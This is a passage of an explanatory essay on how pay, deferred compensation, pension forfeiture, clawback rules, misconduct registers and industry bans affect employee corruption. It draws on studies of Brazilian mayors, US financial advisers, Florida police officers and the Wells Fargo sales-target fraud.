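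This also means that closing one source of illicit income can increase theft from another. Suppose an official has job premiums of 30 still to come and expects to steal building materials worth 60. With a detection probability of 0.10, the threat of losing 90 deters further acts that gain up to 10. If auditors then make it impossible to steal materials, the official has only 30 to lose, which deters only acts that gain up to 3.3, so a bribe of 5 that was too risky before is now worth taking.

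The auditors may still do more good than harm, since the official can no longer steal the 60. But a government that measured only missing materials would overstate the benefit. The evidence from Orissa supports this argument indirectly, because the wage rise made one kind of theft more lucrative rather than closing it off. Raising the official's pay avoids this drawback because it increases what he could lose without increasing what he could steal.

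In Niehaus and Sukhtankar's model, a temporary crackdown also reduces corruption more than a permanent one. Officials who know that the auditors will soon leave have a reason to behave until then to keep the job. Permanent auditing makes the job worth less to a corrupt official, who then has less reason to protect it. Trials of one-off audits, such as Olken's on Indonesian roads, may therefore make auditing look more effective than it would be as a permanent policy.

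### Brazilian mayors who could not run again

Mayors in Brazil may serve only two consecutive terms, so a second-term mayor, unlike a first-term mayor, has no chance of immediate re-election to lose. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used reports from federal audits of municipalities chosen by lottery to compare 270 municipalities run by first-term mayors with 206 run by second-term mayors.

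Auditors linked 5.5 per cent of the federal money they examined to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan estimated that corruption was 27 per cent lower under first-term mayors. After they allowed for differences between the mayors and their towns, the gap was 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 in a municipality that received the average $2 million.

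Second-term mayors had little political career left to protect. Of those in office from 2001 to 2004, only 12 per cent won election as mayor again in 2008, and only 9 per cent ran for higher office. But they also differed from first-term mayors in having already won re-election, so Ferraz and Finan tested several other explanations:

- **Different towns.** Among towns where the previous mayor had only just won or lost re-election, corruption was still 2.8 to 4.7 percentage points lower under first-term mayors, although some of these estimates had wide margins of error.
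- **Political skill.** The difference remained when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election.
- **Practice at stealing.** It also remained when they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had previously served as mayors or local legislators. The researchers could not rule out learning altogether, since a legislator may learn less about stealing than a mayor does.

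The gap was largest, at 9 percentage points, in towns without local media, and small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. One explanation is that journalists and prosecutors deterred second-term mayors too, so the two groups behaved alike, as the two purchasing managers did in the earlier example when detection was very likely. Newspapers may also help voters learn about corruption, which could widen the gap, but voters in towns without local media could still notice an unfinished school or clinic.

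The restraint of first-term mayors may partly reflect a hope of stealing later. In the model that Ferraz and Finan use, a corrupt mayor in the first term passes up an illicit gain r if

r ≤ δ(μ + E).

Here μ is the average illicit gain available in the second term, E is the value the mayor places on holding office, and δ discounts both because they lie in the future. If μ is 50, E is 25 and δ is 0.8, the mayor turns down illicit gains of up to 60. If the mayor could not steal in the second term, that limit would be 20. The election therefore postpones some corruption as well as preventing some.

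The results from India and Brazil support the assumption that people misbehave less when they have a future in the job to protect. They do not show that a higher salary would have the same effect, and in Klasnja and colleagues' study pay seemed to work mainly by changing who became mayor.

### Pay that comes later

An employer can give an employee more to lose by delaying pay instead of increasing it. In Becker and Stigler's full scheme, the employer pays the interest on an official's bond as extra salary and returns the bond itself as a pension, so the official still has something to lose in the final year.

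In 1979 Edward Lazear proposed that firms could deter cheating without requiring a deposit by paying young workers less than they produce and older workers more. A worker dismissed for cheating in mid-career loses the high pay still to come. Lazear used this to explain why firms had compulsory retirement ages, because workers who earn more than they produce would otherwise stay too long.

Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, showed why rising pay does not fully replace a deposit. They treat the wages a worker has given up so far, with interest, as a trust fund that the firm holds and the worker loses if dismissed for shirking. If the worker gains v a year from shirking and the firm detects it at a yearly rate p, the worker stops shirking only when the fund is worth at least v/p.

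Suppose shirking is worth 5 a year, the detection rate is 0.10 and other employers pay 70. The fund then has to reach 50 to deter shirking. A firm that starts workers on 60 adds 10 a year to the fund, so, ignoring interest, new recruits have a reason to shirk for the first five years. Even if the firm paid them nothing at first, the fund would take more than eight months to reach 50. A deposit of 50 would deter shirking from the first day.

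Akerlof and Katz conclude that, without deposits, a firm often does best to pay more than the market rate over a whole career. In the example, a 30-year career at the market rate costs the firm 2,100, or 84 per productive year if the worker shirks and produces nothing for the first five years. Adding 50 to the final payment prevents all the shirking and lowers the cost to about 72 per productive year. Deferred pay therefore does not remove the need for a job premium, although a small one may be enough when the worker receives it at the end.

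The result depends on how much damage new recruits can do. If they produce little at first, the firm may prefer to tolerate some shirking while the fund grows. It can also start recruits in jobs that are easy to supervise and move them to more sensitive work later. A worker who would find it expensive to move, or would struggle to find another job after a dismissal, already has something to lose on the first day.

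There is some evidence that employers use rising pay as Lazear suggested. Stern and Todd (2000), in *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model*, used survey data on older American men. Firms with pension programmes often also had compulsory retirement, which is consistent with the theory. But the men's decisions about early retirement did not fit an important prediction of the model.

Researchers disagree about how age discrimination laws affect delayed pay. Balan, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that the American ban on compulsory retirement discouraged firms from offering young workers contracts that delay pay until later in their careers. *Age Discrimination Laws and Labor Market Efficiency* (1999) reports that pay rose more steeply with age for people who entered the labour market after their state passed such a law. These laws could discourage delayed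 pay by making it harder for firms to end a high salary at a set age, or encourage it by making it harder to dismiss older workers just to avoid paying that salary. The steeper pay suggests that the second effect was stronger. Neither paper measured misconduct, so neither shows whether delayed pay makes employees more honest.

### As retirement or a vesting date approaches

In the earlier example, with a job premium of 30 a year and a detection probability of 0.10, the threat of dismissal weakened as retirement approached. The table adds a pension worth 150 that the employee forfeits if dismissed for misconduct, and again ignores interest.

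| Years until retirement | Largest gain deterred without the pension | Largest gain deterred with the pension |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 16.7 |

A pension deters misconduct most near the end of a career, when the employee has few years left of earning more than they could elsewhere. The employer must be able to withhold it for misconduct, so an ordinary pension that the employee keeps whatever happens adds no deterrent.

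Shares create a similar problem at each vesting date. Suppose an employee receives shares worth 120 and has no other job premium. The shares may vest either all at once after four years or in four yearly parts of 30. In the last column, the employer can also claw back each part for three years after it vests.

| Time since the grant | All vest after four years | A quarter vests each year | A quarter vests each year, with clawback |
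|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Just after two years | 13.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Just after three years | 13.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Just after four years | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each figure is again the largest gain from misconduct that the scheme would deter at a detection probability of 0.10. With a single vesting date, the threat stays constant until that date and then disappears. Yearly vesting weakens it gradually. Clawback keeps most of it in place after the last shares have vested, provided the employer can recover the money. New grants each year would also help maintain the threat, because the employee would always have unvested shares.

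The table assumes that the employer discovers misconduct at once. If discovery usually takes a year, an employee who breaks a rule six months before the single vesting date will probably have the shares by the time anyone finds out. The threat of losing them therefore disappears a year before the vesting date. To deter misconduct that is likely to stay hidden for several years, such as skipping a safety test, an employer would have to delay pay for even longer or rely on clawback.

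### Recovering executives' and bankers' pay

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that made stock exchanges require clawback policies from the companies they list. When a company corrects a material error in its accounts, it must recover the extra incentive pay that executives received over the previous three financial years because of the error, even if they did nothing wrong. The rule applies to pay that depends on financial results, so it does not cover shares that vest only with time.

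The company recovers only the excess. If an executive received a bonus of 100 and the correct figures would have produced 60, the executive repays 40. Repayment alone cannot make deliberate misreporting unprofitable. With a detection probability of 0.10, the executive keeps the extra 40 nine times out of ten and only has to return it the other time. To be deterred, the executive would have to lose a further 360 when caught, through dismissal, forfeiture or a fine. Clawback does stop executives who are caught from keeping the excess, which matters because bonuses and share options can reward misreporting.

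UK rules on bankers' bonuses also target misconduct and poor risk management. In 2014 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, required them to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years, starting with awards made in 2015. Banks must also hold back part of a senior banker's bonus, and can cancel that part before paying it. In October 2025 the regulators shortened the minimum holding period for the most senior managers to four years.

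Shorter deferral leaves an employee with less unpaid money to lose. If a bank pays a deferred bonus in equal yearly parts over four years, half is still unpaid after two years, compared with three-quarters if the payments are spread over eight. Clawback can cover the money already paid, but the bank may have to sue a former employee who has spent it. Forfeiture is easier to enforce because the bank only has to withhold payment.

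The effect of clawback rules on misreporting is hard to measure. Under the US rule, executives lose bonuses when their company corrects its accounts, which gives them a reason to report honestly but also a reason to resist correcting errors. A fall in the number of corrections could therefore reflect either response. A better test would use errors that outsiders find, for example when regulators inspect a random sample of accounts.

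If companies that adopted clawback before the rule required it had better accounts than other companies, that would not show that clawback was the cause. They may also have hired a stricter auditor or replaced their finance director at about the same time.

### Forfeiture of public pensions

In many American states, public officials convicted of certain crimes generally lose some or all of their pensions, though the details differ. The law-journal article *Pension Forfeiture* traces the growth of these laws to efforts against public corruption since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s.

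The penalty can be very large for officials with long service. Suppose a police officer with 25 years' service has a pension worth $600,000. If the chance of conviction is 1 in 100, forfeiture alone deters bribes of up to about $6,100. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it deters bribes only up to about $600. These laws usually require a conviction, so an officer who is only dismissed keeps the pension.

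The size of the penalty depends on length of service rather than on the offence. A recruit who takes a large bribe in the first year has almost no pension to lose, while an officer who takes a small one after 25 years could lose most of the family's retirement income. Akerlof and Katz found that rising pay has the same weakness at the start of a career. The severity of the penalty late in a career may make judges and prosecutors reluctant to convict, which would reduce the chance of punishment for the officers with the most to lose.

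People who disagree about whether forfeiture is fair often disagree about what a pension is. Some see it as a reward for faithful service, which a corrupt official did not earn. Others see it as deferred wages, in which case forfeiture also takes back pay for years of honest work. *Pension Forfeiture* calls the sanction poetic justice at first sight but then questions it in light of the purpose of public pensions.

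*Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the theory of efficiency wages to misconduct by state and local police, including excessive force. The theory probably fits planned corruption better than force used in anger, because an officer who acts in anger may gain no money from it and may not think about the pension at all.

Johnsen and Marcus also warn that many state and city pension funds are badly short of money because they assumed unrealistically high returns. The shortfall could weaken the threat of forfeiture, because officers who doubt they will receive their full pension have less to lose. It could also tempt a city to use forfeiture to save money.

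### Terms that employers ignore or abuse

Forfeiture and clawback deter misconduct only if employees expect the employer to use them. Suppose an employer discovers one case of misconduct in ten but enforces forfeiture in only a quarter of those. The probability of being caught and punished is then 0.025 rather than 0.10. For an employee with unvested shares worth 120, the largest gain from misconduct that forfeiture deters falls from 13.3 to about 3.1.

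An employer may be reluctant to enforce its terms because a lawsuit costs money and attracts publicity, and because directors may have to act against a colleague they chose. They may also prefer not to investigate misconduct that made the company's results look better. A rule that requires the company to recover pay, such as the US exchange rule, gives directors less discretion once the company has corrected its accounts, but they can still influence whether it corrects them.

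Deferred pay, like a bond, also creates the opposite danger that an employer will dismiss honest workers to avoid paying what it promised. Young workers who expected to be cheated in this way would refuse low starting pay. The Cato Institute's *Mandatory Retirement Age Rules* notes that deferred-pay contracts would not work if employers did cheat workers like this, and argues that laws against age discrimination make the contracts more practical.

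Akerlof and Katz assume that employers are honest, but they point out that a firm could exploit even a justified dismissal by delaying it. A firm that catches someone shirking might say nothing and dismiss him just before retirement, when he would lose the most. They note that this would work only if the worker did not know he had been caught, and that in some American states the firm could be sued for unfair dismissal.

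Employers can also use forfeiture for purposes unrelated to misconduct. Under OpenAI's former exit terms, for example, departing staff risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Independent review before any forfeiture would protect honest employees from such uses. If the reviewer, rather than the employer, decided when to enforce forfeiture, the threat would also be more credible.

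## How easily dismissed employees find similar work

High pay deters little where rivals pay the same, because dismissal costs an employee only the gap between the old job and the next one. An engineer who earns 300 a year and can find another job at 300 within three months loses 75 by being dismissed. If the probability of detection is 0.10, that loss deters gains of up to 8.3. The limit was four times as high for the employee in the earlier example who earned only 100 but faced ten years on 70. Deferred pay has the same weakness, because the threat of forfeiting shares deters little if a rival firm will replace them.

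How much an employee loses therefore depends on whether other employers find out about the misconduct, and whether they mind.

### Financial advisers with a record of misconduct

US financial advisers must disclose customer complaints, regulatory penalties and criminal cases to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator. FINRA publishes the disclosures on its BrokerCheck website, where any customer or employer can look them up. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses this register to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. The paper counts six of the register's 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the median settlement was $40,000.

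| Position a year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Nearly half of offenders left their firm within a year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. The gap was much the same when the researchers compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Offenders whose misconduct led to larger payments to customers were more likely to leave. But the register doesn't show whether the firm forced an adviser out. Egan and colleagues also count leaving a job after allegations as one of their six kinds of misconduct, so in some cases the offence and the departure are the same event. For both reasons, it is hard to say exactly how often firms dismiss offenders.

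Of the offenders who left, 44 per cent found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52 per cent of other leavers. Their new firms were about 25 per cent smaller and had fewer followers on a professional networking site. They also paid almost $15,000 a year less than the firms that hired other leavers from the same employer. This is a difference in firms' average pay, so an individual adviser may have lost more or less.

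Some of the other leavers had presumably resigned for better jobs, which would make the offenders' prospects look worse by comparison. Egan and colleagues therefore also studied firms that closed, where every adviser had to find new work, and got similar results.

A rough calculation shows how far re-employment weakens the threat of dismissal. Suppose that an adviser who has to leave the industry loses $50,000 a year, and one who moves to a less desirable firm loses $15,000. Misconduct raises the chance of leaving the industry by 18 percentage points, and 21 per cent of offenders move to another firm, so being caught costs the average offender about $12,000 a year. If every offender had to leave the industry, the average cost would be about $45,500 a year. If the losses last five years and the probability of detection is 0.10, the threat deters gains of up to about $6,750 when some offenders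 find new work in the industry and $25,300 when none do.

### Firms that hire offenders

Among advisers with a misconduct record, 27 per cent are repeat offenders according to the 2017 text of the study, and roughly one-third according to the published version (Egan, Matvos and Seru 2019). If misconduct records were due to chance, the share would be about 2 per cent. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct in a given year, even when the researchers compared them with colleagues at the same firm and location.

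Some firms are far more willing than others to employ advisers with misconduct records. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had such a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. (Oppenheimer said that it had since changed its senior leadership and many of its advisers.) Egan and colleagues found that firms with more misconduct recruited more offenders and were less likely to part with an adviser who offended again. Misconduct raised an adviser's chance of leaving by about 33 percentage points at an average firm, but by only 24 points at firms with a misconduct rate one standard deviation above the average.

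The researchers use the term "matching on misconduct" for the hiring of dismissed advisers by more tolerant firms. It weakens deterrence in two ways. Advisers at a strict firm know that a tolerant one may hire them if they are dismissed. Once they move, they have less to lose, because the new job pays less and the new employer is slower to dismiss. The high rate of repeat offences fits this account, but it would also arise if some people were more inclined to cheat wherever they worked.

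Tolerant firms could not survive if customers avoided them, but Egan and colleagues suggest that many customers don't know that the register exists or can't interpret it. Misconduct was more common at firms that advised ordinary households rather than wealthy or institutional investors. It was also 19 per cent more common in counties where both incomes and college education were below the national average. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since such counties may differ in other ways.

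### Police officers hired after a dismissal

Florida's police agencies seem more reluctant to hire people whom another employer has dismissed. Grunwald and Rappaport, in *The Wandering Officer* (2020), studied 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 agencies in the state between 1988 and 2016. In an average year, about 1,100 serving officers, or 3 per cent of the state's total, had previously been fired by another agency.

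| Officer's history | Found another police job in Florida | Later fired from the new job |
|---|---|---|
| Never fired | 39% | 8.7% |
| Fired from the last job | 17% | 18.4% |
| Fired from an earlier job but not the last | 43% | 14.7% |

For most fired officers, dismissal ended their police career in Florida. The records do not show how many of them looked for another police job or found one in a different state, so the true re-employment rate may be higher. Fired officers who found work took an average of 703 days to do so, compared with 384 days for officers who had never been fired. They also moved to agencies with about 43 per cent fewer officers and 10 per cent less money per officer.

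Fired officers who had voluntarily left at least one later job found work as easily as officers with clean records, although their new employers were still more likely to fire them. Some fired officers went back to the agency that had fired them, and counting them raises the yearly total from about 1,100 to 1,500. Grunwald and Rappaport think that arbitrators had ordered many of these agencies to take the officer back.

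Rehired officers may have lost their new jobs more often because their employers watched them closely or dismissed people readily. To test this, Grunwald and Rappaport compared the rehired officers with officers hired by other agencies within 50 miles and within 90 days of the rehiring. Only 10.8 per cent of that group were later fired. Most of the gap also remained when they allowed for lasting differences between agencies. They conclude that rehired officers probably did behave worse.

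Some police chiefs had expected the opposite, reasoning that someone who has lost a job once will be careful not to lose another. The results count against that view, but they do not show that the threat of dismissal fails to deter officers in general. The threat had already failed to stop the officers who were dismissed for misconduct, and the figures do not include officers who refused a bribe because they feared for their jobs.

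### Managers held responsible for false accounts

Company managers face much harsher penalties once regulators hold them responsible for false accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 per cent had lost their jobs. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed.

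Some of the managers who lost their jobs would have left anyway. If an enforcement case took five years and managers changed jobs as often as financial advisers with clean records, about 65 per cent would have left by the end of the case. But Karpoff and colleagues report that companies explicitly fired most of those who lost their jobs. Many managers also faced restrictions on future employment, fines and losses on their own shares. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28 per cent, and the jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

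These figures describe only people whom the authorities had already named. If they name one responsible manager in ten, a manager deciding whether to falsify the accounts has only about a 9 per cent chance of being named and losing the job. The authorities probably also pursue the most serious cases, so managers who tell smaller falsehoods may keep their jobs more often, even when someone inside the company finds out.

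### Why the penalties differ

Advisers' records are open to everyone, yet advisers found new work more easily after misconduct than Florida's officers did after being fired, so public records alone do not explain the differences. A record matters only if the employer would lose something by ignoring it. An advisory firm whose customers never check the register loses little, whereas a listed company that hires a finance director who has faced a fraud case may alarm its investors and auditors.

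Regulators can override an employer's choice by suspending or revoking a worker's licence, but they seldom do. FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 advisers in 2015. More than five times as many, about 3,900, would have acquired a new misconduct record in a typical year, given about 650,000 registered advisers and a yearly misconduct rate of 0.6 per cent. Police officers in almost every state need a certificate from a state board, but when Grunwald and Rappaport wrote, five states and the District of Columbia had no power to revoke one, and another twenty could do so only after a criminal conviction. As far as the researchers knew, Florida had not revoked the certificate of any rehired officer in their study before the officer started the new job.

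Employers also hire offenders because they need staff. A small police agency with low salaries may have few good applicants. An experienced officer can start work quickly, while a new recruit needs training, which most Florida agencies pay for. The agency may also not bear the full cost of a bad hire, because legal immunity protects officers from many claims and compensation sometimes comes from the city's general budget. Employers that compete for scarce specialists, as AI developers do, have a similar reason to overlook a bad record. However, plentiful jobs also make it safer for an employee to report wrongdoing.

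Sometimes the next employer never learns what happened. An officer may agree to resign so that the exit looks voluntary, which spares the agency a legal fight but leaves the next employer and the public with the risk. A police department in Ohio allowed Tim Loehmann to resign after he lost his composure in firearms training. The Cleveland police then hired him without reading his personnel file, and he later shot and killed twelve-year-old Tamir Rice. Loehmann's resignation concerned his fitness for the job rather than misconduct, but a quiet resignation can hide either.

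### What a register can change

A register makes it harder to hide a dismissal, but it does not oblige employers to reject the person dismissed. For example, if a dismissed employee who earned 100 a year would normally find a similar job within a month, and a register leads three-quarters of employers to refuse to hire them, the search takes about four months. Lost pay rises from 8.3 to 33.3. At a detection probability of 0.10, the largest gain from misconduct that the threat of dismissal deters rises from 0.9 to 3.7. The penalty is still limited because the remaining quarter of employers will hire the employee.

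Grunwald and Rappaport argue that the national index of officers who have lost their certificates covers too little, because some states do not contribute and most misconduct does not lead to decertification. They propose recording at least every dismissal for misconduct, and perhaps every departure. Their model is the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records malpractice payments and some disciplinary actions against US doctors. Recording every departure would make it harder to hide misconduct by negotiating a resignation, provided employers also had to state the circumstances.

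Employers may not report misconduct to a register, even when the law requires it. A 2016 Illinois law required police agencies to notify the state board when an officer left over misconduct. Grunwald and Rappaport cite a 2018 news report that agencies had submitted only 26 names, and that ten of those officers had found other police work. The numbers are too small to show whether the register changed officers' chances of being rehired, but it clearly did not keep offenders out of police work. A harsher register could lead to fewer reports, because an employee whose career is at stake will fight an entry harder and the employer may prefer to settle.

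The adviser study also does not show how much BrokerCheck deters misconduct or the hiring of offenders, since it has no comparison group of advisers whose records were secret. Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, report that several regulators, including FINRA, began to examine firms' hiring of high-risk advisers more closely after the research first circulated. They give no figures on whether firms then hired fewer offenders. But closer examination addresses the main weakness of a register, because it gives firms a reason not to hire offenders even if their customers do not check the records.

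### Industry bans and wrongful accusations

An industry ban prevents even tolerant employers from hiring dismissed employees. Connecticut, for example, prohibits police agencies from hiring officers whom another agency has dismissed. In the earlier example, if a ban kept a dismissed employee out of equally good work for ten years instead of two, the loss would rise from 60 to 300, and the largest gain from misconduct that the threat of dismissal could outweigh would rise from 6.7 to 33.3.

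Employers sometimes dismiss people who have done nothing wrong, and a ban makes that mistake far more costly. Let L be the total loss from dismissal, p the chance that an employee who commits misconduct is dismissed, and f the chance that an honest employee is dismissed by mistake. An employee who would keep the gain from misconduct stays honest if

b ≤ (p − f) × L.

If a dishonest employee has a 0.10 chance of being dismissed (p) and an honest one has a 0.02 chance (f), raising the loss from dismissal (L) from 60 to 300 deters misconduct worth up to 24 to the employee, instead of 4.8. It also raises an honest employee's average loss from mistaken dismissal from 1.2 to 6, and employers may have to make up for this with higher pay, as with large deposits. If f were as high as p, even a lifetime ban would deter nothing, because honest employees would be as likely to be dismissed as dishonest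 ones.

Mistakes and harsh judgments may affect some groups more than others. Matvos and Seru report that 54 per cent of male advisers kept their jobs after misconduct, compared with 45 per cent of women, although the women's offences cost their firms less on average. Half of the men who lost their jobs found new ones, but only a third of the women did. These figures imply that about 23 per cent of male offenders and 37 per cent of female offenders left the industry because of misconduct, at least for a time. The gap disappeared at firms with equal numbers of male and female executives. In Florida, firings accounted for 22 per cent of black officers' departures and 12 per cent of white officers'. Grunwald and Rappaport give discrimination and differences in assigned duties as possible reasons. If a ban relied on employers' decisions, any such bias in those decisions would end careers.

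A ban also excludes many people who would not have offended again. About 18 of every 100 officers whom Florida agencies hired straight after a dismissal were later fired from the new job, compared with 10 to 11 of every 100 new recruits. Hiring recruits instead would have prevented about eight dismissals for every 100 fired officers turned away. The benefit could be larger, since agencies do not discover all misconduct and a ban might also deter officers still in their first job.

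The harm a ban can do is a reason to require an independent hearing first and to let bans expire. Among advisers who stayed in the industry, the chance of new misconduct was 11 per cent in the first year after an offence, about 4 per cent in the fifth and 1.5 per cent in the ninth, compared with 0.6 per cent for advisers in general. If the risk fell only because time passed, a five-year ban would cover the period of greatest risk. If it fell because advisers had worked for years under supervision without offending, a ban would only postpone the risk, and closely supervised work might be safer.

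## When pay and fear of dismissal lead to misconduct

A valuable job can also be a reason to cheat. An employee who expects to be dismissed for missing a sales target can keep the job by inventing sales. This differs from wrongful dismissal, which weakens deterrence, because an employee can do little to prevent a false accusation.

### Dismissal for missing a target

Let m be the chance that an employee who stays honest will miss a target and lose the job for it. As before, p is the chance that an employee who cheats is dismissed, L is the total loss from dismissal and b is any other gain from cheating, such as a bonus. Suppose that cheating always meets the target and that the employee keeps the gain even when caught. Honesty then costs mL on average, while cheating costs pL and brings in b. The employee stays honest if

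b ≤ (p − m) × L.

The table uses a detection probability of 0.10 and doubles the value of the post in the last column.

| Chance that an honest employee is dismissed for missing the target | Largest gain deterred when 300 is at stake | Largest gain deterred when 600 is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | None: cheating is worth 60 even without a bonus | None: cheating is worth 120 even without a bonus |

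In the first two rows, a more valuable job deters more misconduct. In the last row, the employee is more likely to lose the job by being honest than by cheating, so raising the job's value, for example through higher pay, makes cheating more attractive.

How pay varies with results also matters. Suppose two bankers can each earn 130 a year and have an outside option of 70. One has a fixed salary of 130, and the other has a salary of 100 plus a bonus of 30 for meeting a target. In a year when neither can meet the target honestly, the first gains nothing by inventing sales and the second gains 30. Even if the employer never dismisses anyone for missing a target and takes back the bonus from anyone it catches, the threat of losing a salary 30 above the outside option deters only gains of up to 3.3.

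Schools create a similar problem if they reward or dismiss teachers according to pupils' test scores, because a teacher can alter the answers before handing in the papers. Next year's teacher then receives pupils whose marks overstate what they know. If that teacher is honest, the scores will fall and their teaching will look poor, so one teacher's cheating gives the next a reason to cheat.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

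Between 2002 and 2016, employees of the US bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts and other products that were fraudulent or that customers had not authorised. The bank admitted this in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in February 2020, and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

The misconduct took place in Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Its strategy was to sell more products to each existing customer. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from an outside law firm, describes how managers pursued this strategy. They called the yearly sales targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The division ranked regions and districts by sales, and some managers phoned their branches several times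 a day to check progress. Each January the daily targets rose further. From 2008 onwards, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month.

Branch staff forged signatures and ordered cards in customers' names. They also opened accounts without permission and moved some of the customers' money into them so that the accounts would count as genuine sales, a practice called simulated funding. Consultants identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that may have involved this practice, though some of those customers may have wanted the accounts. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* notes that lawyers for former executives have criticised the method behind such estimates.

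The bonuses for sales were small. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker who made about 9 qualifying sales a day could receive $250, and one who made 13 could receive $800. By comparison, a banker earning, for example, $30,000 a year who was dismissed and took three months to find similar work would lose $7,500, which is 30 times the smaller bonus.

The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in dismissal or resignation. The employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. They had a motive to blame their managers, and the lawyers did not choose the records at random. However, one of the bank's own investigators had also reported in 2004 that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs if they missed their targets. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the targets and no longer dismissing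 people for missing them. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer employees for this kind of cheating after changing their incentive schemes.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, brought charges against five former executives in January 2020. Its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* alleges that the bank dismissed about 8,520 employees for poor sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. According to the Department of Justice, the bank dismissed just over 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016 for sales misconduct that affected customers.

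These totals suggest that missing a target put an employee's job at risk at least as much as cheating did. They aren't enough to calculate the two probabilities in the condition, because nobody knows how many honest employees missed their targets or how many employees cheated. The larger total may also include people dismissed for other failings in their sales work, and the directors' investigation did not establish how many lost their jobs for missing targets.

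Testimony from the bank's head of investigations is more direct. According to the OCC, she agreed that a manager was almost certain to find out about a missed target, while an employee who issued an unauthorised product had very little chance of being caught. This matches the last row of the table if managers often dismissed people who missed their targets, and several employees wrote to senior executives that managers did this.

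The OCC's notice contains allegations, and the cases ended without a ruling from a federal appeals court. An administrative judge recommended a $10 million penalty for the division's former risk officer, and the head of the agency imposed it. American Banker reports that the agency later settled with her without requiring her to pay anything. The OCC (2025) also settled with two former audit executives for $150,000 in total. The facts in the agreement with the Department of Justice are more reliable because the bank accepted them as true.

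### Why thousands of dismissals did not stop the practice

Until about 2012, the bank learned of unauthorised accounts only when a customer or a colleague complained. It then began to search its data for suspicious patterns, but the OCC alleges it set the threshold so high that hardly anyone exceeded it. From July 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding, and the monitoring team referred only the worst 0.01 per cent, or three people, for investigation. Not all of the 30,000 were guilty, but an employee who cheated just enough to meet the target could expect to stay well below the threshold.

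The bank also stopped this monitoring for several months after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales culture in late 2013. According to the OCC, it did so to limit the number of dismissals. Wells Fargo's directors say the bank was concerned about how many people it was firing and wanted to find the cause of the problem. The pause made misconduct less likely to be caught while the targets remained in force.

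Dismissals could also have left the branches with a larger share of dishonest staff. Suppose 50 of 100 bankers cheat, and the employer catches and dismisses five of them. It also dismisses 15 of the 50 honest bankers for missing the target. The branches then have 45 cheats and 35 honest bankers, so the share of cheats rises from 50 to 56 per cent. The real figures are unknown, but the division often promoted people for high sales. In every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015, at least 30 per cent of its staff left, and their replacements faced the same targets with less experience.

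False sales also pushed the targets up. The bank has admitted that the division's leaders wanted sales to grow each year and rarely allowed for the false or unused accounts in the previous year's total. If customers want 100 products a year and the target rises from that level by 10 per cent annually, staff who sell only what customers want will miss the target by 10 sales in the first year and by 61 in the fifth.

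Quality checks led to new kinds of cheating, because they gave employees more measures to falsify and left the threat of dismissal in place. The division gave credit for a new account only if it contained money, which was one reason employees moved customers' money into new accounts. It also surveyed customers, so some employees entered false phone numbers to keep dissatisfied customers out of the survey. The directors describe a branch manager whose instructions led to the loss of at least 192 customers' phone numbers.

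Senior managers misread the dismissals. In November 2013 the chief executive learned that the bank had dismissed about 1 per cent of the division's staff for sales misconduct, and he and other leaders took this as evidence that almost everyone else was honest. But the figure counted only the people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in twenty, a fifth of the staff would have been cheating. The directors add that because the bank dismissed 1 per cent every year, well over 1 per cent had cheated over time.

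Almost everyone who left because of an investigation worked in a branch. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people senior to a branch manager were dismissed or resigned after such investigations. The managers who set the targets could therefore benefit from the sales with little risk to their own jobs. Some managers in branches told staff to cheat, so bankers who refused could displease the person who judged their performance.

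The bank lowered its targets slightly in 2013 and again in 2014, and abolished them in the autumn of 2016. The data improved over this period.

| Measure | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts into which customers put money | About 90% in 2005, below 80% in 2012 | Above 95% by 2016 |
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 1,469 in late 2013 | 958 in early 2016 |
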